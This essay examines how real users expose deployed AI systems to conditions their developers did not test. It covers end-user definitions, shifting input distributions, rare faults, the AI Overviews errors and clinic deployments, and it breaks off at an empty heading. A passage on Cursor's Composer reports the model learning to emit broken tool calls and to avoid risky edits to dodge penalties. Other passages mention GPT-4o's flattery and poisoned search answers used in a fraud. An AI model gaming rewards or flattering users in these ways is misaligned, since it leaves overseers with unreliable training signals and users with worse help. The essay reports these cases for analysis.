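# How end users expose deployed AI systems to conditions their developers did not anticipate

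## Who is the end user of an AI system?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Some of these systems are built almost solely for that purpose. But the ban also covers general image tools whose makers never intended such images, if users can readily produce them and the maker has no adequate safeguards.

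Unanticipated conditions arise because developers test an AI system on inputs they choose, and other people then use it with different inputs, for different purposes and in different circumstances. Pre-release testing is all evaluation done before a system, or an update to it, reaches its general users. Deployment is the step of putting the system into use. *Appendix A* of the risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists deployment tasks, including piloting the system, checking that it works with older software and evaluating users' experience. A pilot with volunteers can belong to either phase, depending on how widely the system is already in use.

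An unanticipated condition is an input, purpose, user or setting that the developer's design and tests did not cover. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a related idea, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. A developer may fail to cover a use that anyone could have predicted, as arguably happened with the image tools. The condition is then unanticipated, even though the law would treat it as foreseeable.

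A test can also include every kind of input but in the wrong proportions. The input distribution is the relative frequency of each kind of input a system receives. If kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of real use, and the system fails on a fraction *fᵢ* of such inputs, then the failure rate in use is Σ *pᵢfᵢ*. A test whose inputs come in shares *qᵢ* measures Σ *qᵢfᵢ*. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 per cent of homework questions and 20 per cent of questions about drug doses. On a test set of 95 homework questions and 5 dose questions, its expected failure rate is just under 2 per cent. If real users ask 70 homework questions for every 30 dose questions, the same model fails 6.7 per cent of the time. A kind of input missing from the test has a *qᵢ* of zero, so its failures add nothing to the measured rate, however common they are in use. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production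 systems* (Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, 2021), a paper about the European Central Bank, calls a shift between the two distributions particularly difficult to notice.

Real use, though, is always somebody's use, and an AI system usually has several people around it.

### Six roles around one system

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, a paper on how to explain a model's decisions, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that an explanation has to be addressed to someone. They described six roles that person might have.

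Creators build the system. Some own its intellectual property and others implement it. Operators give the system its inputs and receive its outputs directly. Executors use those outputs to make decisions, and decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect. Data-subjects are people whose personal data was used to train the system. Examiners audit or investigate it. One person can hold any combination of roles. Every system has creators, operators and executors, but the other roles may be absent.

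A bank's loan-scoring system illustrates the different roles people can have in relation to an AI system. The model has learned from earlier borrowers which incomes, ages and addresses tend to go with repayment, and it estimates the risk of each new applicant. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) assigns the roles roughly as follows. The clerk who types in the applicant's details and receives the score is an operator. The loan officer who relies on the score to accept or refuse the application is the executor. The applicant is the decision-subject, the earlier borrowers are data-subjects, and regulators are the examiners. In the United States, examiners have a framework, OCC (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It covers the examination of banks' use of AI in credit decisions and other business, with parts on permitted use,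 testing and outside vendors.

Tomsett and colleagues assign the role of executor differently. In their version, the employee who faces the customer announces the decision, but senior staff are the executors because they settled beforehand which scores lead to which terms. The difference matters when an applicant is unusual. Suppose a deckhand on a fishing boat earns most of the year's money in four months. The clerk has to fit this into one field marked "income", and the loan officer sees the resulting risk score but not the clerk's choice. If senior staff set the rule in advance, the people who made the decision never see the case. The deckhand knows what is odd about the application but has no access to the system. The bank is also reluctant to open it up because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, a lender may worry that applicants who understand the score will game it.

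With a consumer chatbot, one person fills most of these roles. Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios don't include a chatbot, but their route-planning app is similar. The driver asks for a route, chooses one and drives it, and so is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor about their own rash also fills all three roles, and becomes a data-subject too if the company trains later models on the conversation. No clerk narrows the question to fit a form, and no colleague reviews the answer before the user acts on it. When the user asks about a daughter's or an elderly father's rash, the roles are again split between people.

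### Rival definitions

"End user" is not one of the six roles, and other writers apply the term to different people. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the end user as the person who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it. That fits the loan officer well. But the paper also refers to "end users affected by the model", which sounds more like the applicant, and it classes loan officers as "domain experts".

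Mougan and colleagues define end users as people who use the final results or are affected by them, which for statistics from the European Central Bank can mean the general public. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) define the end user of an explanation by its purpose. One of their examples is a system that police departments use to predict which officers are at risk of misconduct or unjustified force. The end user is the developer when the task is to find errors in the model, internal affairs staff when they are deciding whether to step in, and a flagged officer when that officer wants to dispute the score. Many other schemes would not count the flagged officer as a user.

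Two further definitions distinguish end users from the people a system affects. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is being revised, describes end users as individuals or groups who use a system for specific purposes and interact with it in a specific context. Their skills range from those of AI experts to those of first-time technology users. Affected individuals and communities need not interact with the system. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from NIST's list but limits end users to those who use a model's output for an organisational goal, which, taken literally, excludes everybody who uses a chatbot at home.

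The table applies each definition to the same four people. Its last row shows the AI Act's nearest term.

| Definition | Clerk | Loan officer | Applicant | Person at home with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues: consumes the output or decides on it | yes | yes | unclear | yes |
| Mougan and colleagues: uses the results or is affected by them | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NIST: uses the system for a specific purpose | yes | yes, if in contact with the system | no | yes |
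| Kuehnert and colleagues: uses the output for an organisational goal | yes | yes | no | no |
| AI Act: "deployer" | no, the bank is | no, the bank is | no | no |

For the study of unanticipated conditions, it makes most sense to define end users by their use of the output. An end user is then a person who uses an AI system's output for their own purpose or work, whether or not they type the input themselves. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a doctor consults a system about treatment, because the doctor acts on the advice and is responsible for it, but the patient makes the final decision. Under the definition used here, a patient who chooses between treatments in this way is an end user. A loan applicant whose score is used by a bank is better described as an affected person, someone about whom others decide with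 an AI system's help.

Mougan and colleagues' broader definition has an advantage, because people are harder to overlook once they count as users. But it groups people who bring new inputs to a system with people who can only report what its output did to them, and researchers have to reach the two groups in different ways.

### The person at home in EU law

The AI Act does not define "user". Its nearest term is "deployer", a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The July 2026 amendment changed other parts of Article 3 but not this definition. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Article 2(10) also exempts people from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal, but it calls them "deployers who are natural persons",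 even though the definition excludes them.

Either way, a person who asks a chatbot at home about a recipe or a divorce has no deployer's duties. The company that supplies the chatbot is still a "provider" and has its own duties, which for some systems include monitoring after release. The person at home may be one of the "affected persons" to whom the Act applies under Article 2(1)(g), though Article 3 does not define that phrase either. One smaller consequence is that "instructions for use" are by definition information for the deployer, so they are not officially addressed to the person at home.

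Whether a person counts as a deployer depends on what they are using the system for. A self-employed translator who uses a chatbot at home for personal tasks becomes a deployer when she pastes in a client's contract, because she is then acting professionally, and she remains one for as long as the job lasts.

The exclusion also affects the new ban on *using* a system to make the sexual images, which applies where "the deployer" uses it for that purpose. Read literally, the ban does not cover someone who makes such a picture at home for private reasons, because that person is not a deployer. This is an odd gap in a ban on use, since such users may be common. The rules for suppliers still apply, and the European Union notes in the regulation's preamble that the conduct may break other laws, including criminal law.

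The Act's use of "operator" can mislead readers who know the research literature. In the Act, an operator is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, whereas Tomsett and colleagues use the word for the person who uses the system directly. American usage is not settled either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, listed the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

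### Hard cases

Many companies build products on a model that another company developed. Such a company looks like a user to the model's developer, because it sends inputs and receives outputs, but to the people who use the product it is the maker. The AI Act also treats it as a maker and calls it a "downstream provider". The model's developer tested the model without the product around it, and the downstream provider may know little about how the model behaves. NIST warns that third-party technology may be opaque and that the supplier's tolerance for risk may differ from the buyer's. Under the July amendment, when a new company takes over the provider's role for a high-risk system, the original provider generally has to supply documentation, technical access and information about known limitations and failures. These obligations all run from the original provider to the new one. Information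 about what end users do with the product would have to pass from the new provider back to the original one, and may never reach it.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can themselves use other AI systems. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to rebook a cancelled flight, and the agent negotiates with the airline's chatbot. Tomsett and colleagues expected machines to fill more of the roles they define over time, and here the agent is the operator of the airline's system. Whether the traveller or the agent is the executor depends on whether the agent asks before it pays. The traveller remains the end user because the new ticket serves the traveller's purpose, although this fits less well with NIST's wording, which requires the end user to interact with the system. The airline may have tested its chatbot with angry customers but never with an agent that sends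 forty messages a minute. Foreseeable misuse under the EU's AI Act includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems.

Bystanders are people whom a system affects even though they neither use it nor apply for anything, such as the woman in a fake sexual image. She fits both Tomsett and colleagues' definition of a decision-subject and NIST's definition of an affected individual, because another person's decision to make the image affects her. Under the July amendment, whether the image is lawful depends on her consent, so she has a legal say over a system she may not know exists. In Tomsett and colleagues' scenario of a military operation, the decision-subject is the target "or agent identified as the target", which includes someone the system has mistaken for the target.

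A child who uses a parent's chatbot account is clearly an end user, and is also the operator, executor and decision-subject. Because the account belongs to an adult, the child's homework questions appear in the developer's data as an adult's. In the medical scenario, Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a parent may act as executor for a patient who is a minor. On the shared account, by contrast, the child decides what to do with the answer, and the parent may have no part in it.

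### Who gets counted

How a study defines end users can change its results. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that explanations of model decisions mostly serve the engineers who build the models and seldom reach end users. They summarise eight deployed uses. Engineers are the audience in five, and the other three serve loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. If these three groups fit Bhatt and colleagues' own definition of end users, people who make decisions based on a model's output, then three of the eight uses serve end users. If they are classed as domain experts instead, none do, though engineers are the main audience either way.

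The figures in Kuehnert and colleagues' review also depend on how end users are defined. The review collected 226 tools for responsible AI, such as checklists and software for detecting bias, and found evidence that someone had checked the tool's usability or effectiveness for only 82. Of those 82, 78.0 per cent address developers, 11.0 per cent (nine tools) address end users and 9.8 per cent (eight tools) address impacted communities. Mougan and colleagues' definition would merge the last two groups. Since at least one tool serves both, the merged share would be between 11 and just under 20 per cent. That is still far below the developers' share, so the definition affects only the size of the imbalance. A person who uses a chatbot for private purposes does not fit neatly into either the end-user or the impacted-community group.

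The larger effect comes earlier, when researchers decide whom to survey or recruit for usability tests. If "user" means the bank's staff, a survey about the loan system will reach clerks and loan officers, who may honestly report that it works well. The usage log, the stored record of what users sent to the system and what it answered, will contain the income figure the clerk typed for the deckhand but nothing about the four months. Repayment data will not reveal the error either, because an applicant whom the bank refused has no loan to repay. To find out about the deckhand, the bank would have to ask the people it turned down. Chatbot data have similar gaps. A survey of account holders reaches the parent but misses the child, and a log may not distinguish an agent's messages from a traveller's.

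## How does ordinary use create situations that developers did not foresee?

Even if the bank and the chatbot company added cases like the deckhand and the child on the parent's account to their tests, they could still misjudge how often their systems would fail, because people change what they ask after release. In the formula for the failure rate in use, Σ *pᵢfᵢ*, a developer can estimate the failure fractions *fᵢ* before release, but the shares *pᵢ* depend on users and can change at any time.

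Suppose an assistant fails on 0.1 per cent of routine requests and 20 per cent of requests for personal advice (both numbers are invented). When advice makes up 1 per cent of use, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.3 per cent. As users get comfortable with the assistant, advice grows to 15 per cent of use, and the failure rate rises tenfold to 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 20, or about 3.1 per cent. The model has not changed, and if the developer repeated the original test, the result would still be 0.3 per cent. Requests for advice already accounted for two-thirds of failures at the start, but the low overall rate gave the developer little reason to investigate.

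*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. In the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. In the categories that changed most, the new model made the bigger difference. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions while they were in service, so users did not cause all of the variation. The paper lists world events, new third-party tools and the time of year among the things that can change what people send.

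### Faults too rare for a test

Some faults escape a test only because the test is small. If each message independently has probability *p* of producing a fault, the chance that a test of *n* messages produces it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test of one million messages therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of showing a fault that occurs once in 10 million messages.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. A fault that occurs once in 10 million messages would have occurred about 260 times a day in June 2025, compared with about 45 times a day a year earlier.

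A system can pass a test without a single failure and still have a failure rate above zero. Under the statistical "rule of three", the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. The rule is based on the failure rate *p* at which a test would have no failures only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The table applies the rule to tests of different sizes.

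| Test messages without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 2.6 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 7,800 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 260 |

The rule holds only if the test messages are a random sample of real use and the graders recognise every failure. If they catch only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The developer also learns less from a million messages sent by a few thousand people than from one message from each of a million people, because one person's messages tend to resemble each other.

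Tests of 30 million messages are rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at hundreds to thousands of queries. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that gets a safe answer once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a dangerous one. The researchers estimated that chance for each query instead of recording a pass or fail. They then extended the trend among the ten riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be.

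In misuse tests that used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for a danger that the developer has already named, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. But a language model wrote the test queries, and the method assumes that real users send the same kinds of query, so it cannot forecast failures on kinds of input that the test leaves out.

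### Eating rocks

In May 2024, Google released AI Overviews, short AI-written answers that appear with search results, to everyone in the United States. Its tests had a gap, and within a couple of weeks people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to eat rocks and to use glue to keep the cheese on a pizza.

Google said it had tested the feature extensively through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), evaluations on samples of typical queries, and a trial on a portion of live search traffic. These tests were unlikely to include "How many rocks should I eat?" because practically nobody had ever asked Google that question.

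The answer about eating rocks came from a safeguard that keeps AI Overviews from relying on the language model's memory alone. Google's ranking system first finds relevant web pages, and the model is supposed to present only what the top results support. Few serious pages discuss how many rocks a person should eat, a gap that Google calls a "data void", but a geological software company had republished a satirical piece on the subject on its website. The system found this page, one of the only ones on the topic, and repeated its contents accurately. The pizza advice came from a discussion forum. In a small number of other cases, the system misread ordinary web pages.

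The episode also changed the input distribution. After the screenshots spread, many people tried the rocks question on Google, so the query that had triggered the failure became more common.

Some of the screenshots were fake. Google said a very large number were, including some that appeared to show dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. It said those answers had never appeared and invited people to repeat the searches. A repeat search is weak evidence either way, because Google was removing answers that broke its policies. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that later versions of Overviews can also differ between identical searches made seconds apart. The number of viral screenshots is therefore a poor guide to how often the system failed.

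Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved the detection of nonsensical queries, which should not produce an overview, and limited the use of satire. It restricted the use of forum posts and other user-written content where they might mislead, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had not helped much. It also reported finding a policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, not ordinary mistakes, and it includes each query only once, even if a million people try it.

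The changes did not fully solve the problem. In April 2025 users discovered that searching Google for an invented saying followed by the word "meaning" could produce a confident explanation. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) gives the example "you can't lick a badger twice", which Google's overview explained as a warning that nobody can trick the same person twice. Google again attributed the errors to data voids. Schwartz's *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (2026) reports that by October 2026 an overview could respond to a random string of letters by suggesting that it might be a typo. Schwartz still complained that AI will rarely admit to not knowing something.

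Later measurements of accuracy have the opposite sampling problem. The AI company Oumi put 4,326 benchmark questions to Google for the *New York Times* and found that the overviews were right 85 per cent of the time in October and 91 per cent in February, after Google had upgraded the model. Google objected that the questions did not reflect what people actually search for. The objection is reasonable, since the benchmark includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, according to The Decoder, and the overviews are probably more accurate on everyday searches. However, a sample of everyday searches had already missed the question about eating rocks.

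### New purposes and new wording

People also find new uses for a system they already have. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 to 73 per cent of ChatGPT's consumer traffic between June 2024 and June 2025, mainly because existing users changed what they used it for rather than because new kinds of user joined. Even if a developer had tested the system on everything a perfectly representative group of users asked in 2024, the mix of requests in those tests would have been out of date a year later.

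A change in what users ask for can lower a system's overall failure rate if the fastest-growing kind of request is one it handles well. For example, requests for information or advice grew faster than requests to produce something, such as an email, and users also rated the information and advice more highly.

Users can also word a request in ways developers did not expect, even when its purpose is familiar. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots that identified medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy in the laboratory did much worse when volunteers described the problem themselves. Test questions tend to be complete and well spelled, whereas a worried parent may leave out the child's age or mention the fever only at the end.

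The language a person uses can also affect how well a system answers. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution by asking it 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but 14 of the questions got different scores in different languages, and for one the gap between the best and worst language was 9 points. An automatic grader also labelled some of the low-scoring answers "excellent". This was a small pilot by a company with its own testing method to promote, and a difference in score is only a hint that something is wrong. Still, a visitor who asked that one question in its lowest-scoring language would have got a far worse answer than the average suggests.

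### Poor light and slow internet

People may use a system for exactly the task its developer planned, but in surroundings that differ from the laboratory. A well-known example is a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand had 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients. Nurses could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read a patient's photographs. Google's system read eye scans with more than 90 per cent accuracy and could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics to see how the system worked in practice.

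The main problem was image quality. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, set it to reject images below a certain standard. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. If it read 90 per cent of the accepted images correctly, it would have given a correct reading for only about 72 of every 100 images the nurses took. Accuracy measured only on accepted images would not reflect these rejections.

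Each rejection also meant that the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph and spent time retaking or editing it. The system also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that only ten had been screened after two hours.

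The system worked well when it worked, and one nurse who had been screening 1,000 patients on her own became, in Beede's word, "unstoppable". The researchers solved part of the problem without changing the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the unreadable images alongside the patients' records, so those patients were no longer all referred automatically. According to a journal commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a later study used a deep-learning system in real time at primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme.

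### Long conversations and stored memory

Most benchmarks give a model the whole task in one message, but users often spread it over several. A teacher who wants a seating plan may start with the number of pupils, then remember two who fight, and mention the one who needs to sit in the front row only after seeing a draft.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested models on benchmark instructions split into pieces, with at most one piece given per turn of a simulated conversation. Average performance fell from 90 per cent to 65 per cent. Every model did worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest at the time. Once a model made a mistake, it usually did not recover. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations, which suggests that much of the drop comes from incomplete information and not from length alone.

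Later papers disagree about the cause. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* attributes the problem to unreliability, meaning that the same model can do well in one attempt and badly in the next. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the model misreads what the user wants and drifts further from it with each turn. In its experiments, performance recovered substantially after adding a step that rewrites the user's messages to make the intention clearer, which is hard to explain if the model simply cannot cope with several turns.

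*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) changed the model instead, using its own answers to full instructions to train it to answer the same instructions given in pieces. Small models trained this way reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. In May 2026, though, even the leading models still did worse when instructions came in pieces. All three studies use tasks whose full instruction exists from the start, but a real user may not know what they want until they see the first answer, and may correct a misunderstanding or give up.

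Long conversations are hard to test because the number of possible conversations grows very quickly with length. If a user could send any of 20 kinds of message at each turn, there would be 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, different sequences of ten messages. Most would be harmless variations on each other, but testers can try only a tiny share of them. A failure that depends on the order of the messages may not appear when a tester tries each message separately.

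Stored memory lets a chatbot use remarks from months earlier. Suppose a user mentions an eating disorder in March and asks for a low-calorie recipe in June. If the chatbot has kept the earlier remark, its input in June includes both the remark and the request, which may change the right answer. A tester who sends the same request from a new account would not test that combination. Each long-term user therefore gives the system inputs that nobody else can reproduce exactly.

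Memory of this kind does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares it to looking something up. Someone who finds a harmful document in the material that the model consults can delete it, but something harmful that a model has learned in its weights is much harder to remove.

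### When users and systems adapt

People adjust to the systems they use. Google reported that users of AI Overviews were asking longer and more complex questions because they knew Google could now help with them. An improvement can therefore lead users to submit harder inputs, which offset part of the gain in accuracy. The Thai nurses also adapted by editing photographs to get them past the quality check, so the system received altered images that its developers may not have planned for either.

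Users may also check less as a system gets better. The Decoder suggests that accuracy of around 90 per cent is enough for most people to stop clicking through to the source. In Oumi's test, answers were more accurate after the upgrade but harder to confirm, because the share of correct answers that the linked pages failed to fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent.

Some systems now adapt to their users. Developers of leading chatbots have usually fixed a model's weights before testing and releasing it, so the test results describe the model people use until the next version replaces it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that refuses some security questions but keeps learning from its users. Many of the people who push back are professionals with good reasons, so an assistant that learns from users' satisfaction might gradually refuse less often, without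 anyone attacking it. The test results from before release would then no longer describe the model in use. In January 2026, the Initiative thought that learning of this kind at scale was still far off for leading models.

By March, one company was already close to the continuous learning that the Initiative describes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor trained its Composer model on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and uses these to adjust the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Learning is not quite continuous, since each version is still fixed and tested before release, but test results may be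 out of date within hours because a new version may have replaced the one tested.

Cursor reports modest gains from A/B tests, trials in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 per cent.

The training also produced two unexpected faults. Composer uses tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor had been discarding examples in which it called a tool incorrectly. Broken calls therefore went unpenalised while failed attempts did not, so Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the rewards.

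Asking a question is often the right thing to do, so a single user would have had little reason to suspect a fault, and the pattern showed up only across many users. Training on users' reactions can have subtler effects, such as the flattery that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o produced. Through this training, one person's unusual habits can also slightly affect the version everyone else gets the next day.

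### Agents on other people's computers

An agent that acts on a user's files and accounts encounters conditions that are not in the user's message. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete duplicate photographs from a laptop. The request is ordinary, and the agent may have passed a hundred tests like it. On this laptop, however, one folder is shared with the user's sister, and deleting a photograph there also removes her copy. She never used the system, and the developer and the user may not have thought of her.

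The failure-rate formula understates this kind of problem because it counts every failure equally, whether it is a bad recipe or a lost photograph album. Multiplying each term by the harm the failure does, Σ *pᵢfᵢhᵢ*, gives a better measure of the expected harm, though someone has to choose the values of *hᵢ*.

Testing agents realistically is also difficult. Williams and colleagues note that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which depend on or change files, websites or services outside the conversation. Rebuilding these for a test is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on real accounts would risk the damage that the test is meant to prevent, such as leaked information or deleted files. Even a brief connection fault can matter because, according to the paper, models often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly fails. A test environment in which every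 tool works would not reveal this problem.

Jackson and colleagues, by contrast, say that in their experience simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the agent. Both views can be true, because a coding project can often be copied into a closed test environment with most of what it needs, but someone's email account, bank and shared folders cannot. To recreate the case of the laptop with the shared folder, a tester would have to reproduce both the user's vague request and the sister's link to the files.

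### Honest use and what developers could have known

Google said some of the searches in May 2024 were nonsensical and seemed intended to produce errors. It is reasonable to treat such searches differently from sincere ones, but the wording of a query alone does not show which kind it is. A six-year-old might sincerely ask how many rocks to eat. Most people who typed invented sayings into Google in April 2025 were having fun, but Android Authority points out that people also use it to check things they only partly remember. Someone who has misheard a saying sends the same kind of query as someone joking, and has more reason to believe the answer.

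Honest users and people trying to cause an error differ in how often they send each input and what they do next. An honest user who gets a good answer usually moves on, while someone trying to cause an error changes the wording and tries again. Those repeated queries are not a random sample, so neither the rule of three nor a failure rate from ordinary traffic applies to them. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also leave out attackers who adjust their approach between attempts.

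Deliberate manipulation can also affect honest users. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an alleged fraud in which an Oregon man and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women. According to the FBI, the man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player. A woman who looked him up would have been acting sensibly. A test of honest queries would not have caught this unless it also included dishonest web pages.

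Whether a developer could have foreseen a condition depends partly on how specific the prediction has to be. Google could not be expected to think of the rocks question, but silly questions and satirical websites were nothing new, and the company already knew about data voids. Its repairs were meant to cover whole groups of queries, including ones it had not yet seen, so it could have tested for such groups earlier. The light in the Thai clinics was even easier to discover, since any visitor would have noticed it, and Google did find the problem by visiting, before it introduced the system widely. Cursor might have spotted the missing penalty for broken tool calls by reviewing its reward rules, although this is easier to say in hindsight.

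Developers can fairly reply that they cannot check everything. For every satirical page about rocks there are thousands of other oddities that would have done no harm, and a team that tested them all would never release anything. Testing could not realistically have covered some conditions, such as a news event after release, a tool that another company had not yet built, or a fault that shows up once in 10 million messages. The reply is weaker where a quick check was available. A few dozen people typing in strange questions for an afternoon would probably have found the trouble with satire, even if none of them had asked about rocks.

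## Whose needs shape the design and testing of AI systems?

The faults that a few dozen testers find in an afternoon depend on who the testers are and what the developer asks them to look for. The developer makes these choices late in a longer process, and a user's need can be lost at any step. Someone other than the user writes the need down as a requirement. An engineer chooses a metric to represent it, a team collects test cases, and a manager uses the results to decide whether to release the system.

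### From a need to a release decision

A hypothetical pharmacy chain wants a voice assistant to take repeat prescription orders over the phone. One customer has a stammer and needs the assistant to wait until she has finished her sentence.

The need of the woman with the stammer may never become a requirement. Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that teams rarely build machine-learning systems from a full specification, which leaves most decisions to data scientists. They propose a diagram of 59 concerns for project teams to work through, with user experience as one of its five parts. The diagram is meant to help business owners, domain experts, designers, engineers and data scientists understand each other. End users are not on that list, so someone from one of those groups has to represent her need.

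People who speak for users can guess wrong about what those users want. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) cites a comparison of what developers and workers wanted from AI at work. Developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination, whereas workers preferred systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical. For example, a polite but strict assistant would ask a customer to repeat herself every time she got stuck.

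Even if the need reaches the specification, as "the assistant must understand customers who speak with interruptions", the engineers still need a way to measure whether the system meets it. A common measure for speech is the word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S*, *D* and *I* count the words that the system substituted, deleted or inserted and *N* is the number of words the person spoke. If the assistant cuts in after four words and has transcribed all four correctly, the error rate for that turn is zero, because the word error rate does not measure whether the assistant interrupted the customer.

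Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, report that machine-learning practitioners have trouble turning a real-world concept into a precise technical description. A speech therapist would have spotted the problem with the word error rate immediately, but the people who could correct practitioners often have no way to contribute. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that clinicians, teachers and people with relevant personal experience are often well placed to notice how AI affects users, but may lack the technical skills to build a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule).

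The team might add a count of interruptions to its test, but if the test recordings come from fluent speakers reading complete sentences aloud, the assistant will hardly ever interrupt. In the failure-rate formula, the customer's kind of speech then has a share of zero in the test. The choice of test data can also leave out languages other than English. Critics cited by Schwartz and colleagues say that AI benchmarks focus narrowly on English.

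The last loss can happen even when the recordings include people who stammer. Suppose they make up 1 per cent of the test, in line with their share of customers. The old version of the assistant interrupts fluent speakers in 5 per cent of turns and people who stammer in 20 per cent. The new version interrupts fluent speakers in 4 per cent and people who stammer in 40 per cent. The overall rate falls from 5.15 per cent (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 20) to 4.36 per cent (0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 40). A manager who sees only the overall rate will approve a version that interrupts customers who stammer twice as often as before.

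Measurements taken after release may also miss the problem. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, response times, retention and completed tasks show whether a system achieves the deployer's goals, but not whether it achieves the user's or how much of the work of repairing mistakes falls on the user. If the customer gets her prescription on the sixth attempt, the pharmacy still records a completed order.

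End users are also seldom the audience for evaluation results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes four kinds of evaluation, which help engineers improve a model, decision-makers choose one, operators and regulators judge whether a system is ready for use, and researchers learn what models can do in general. A person at home might count as a decision-maker when choosing between chatbots, but none of the four is mainly for the people who will use the system.

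### Evidence from papers and interviews

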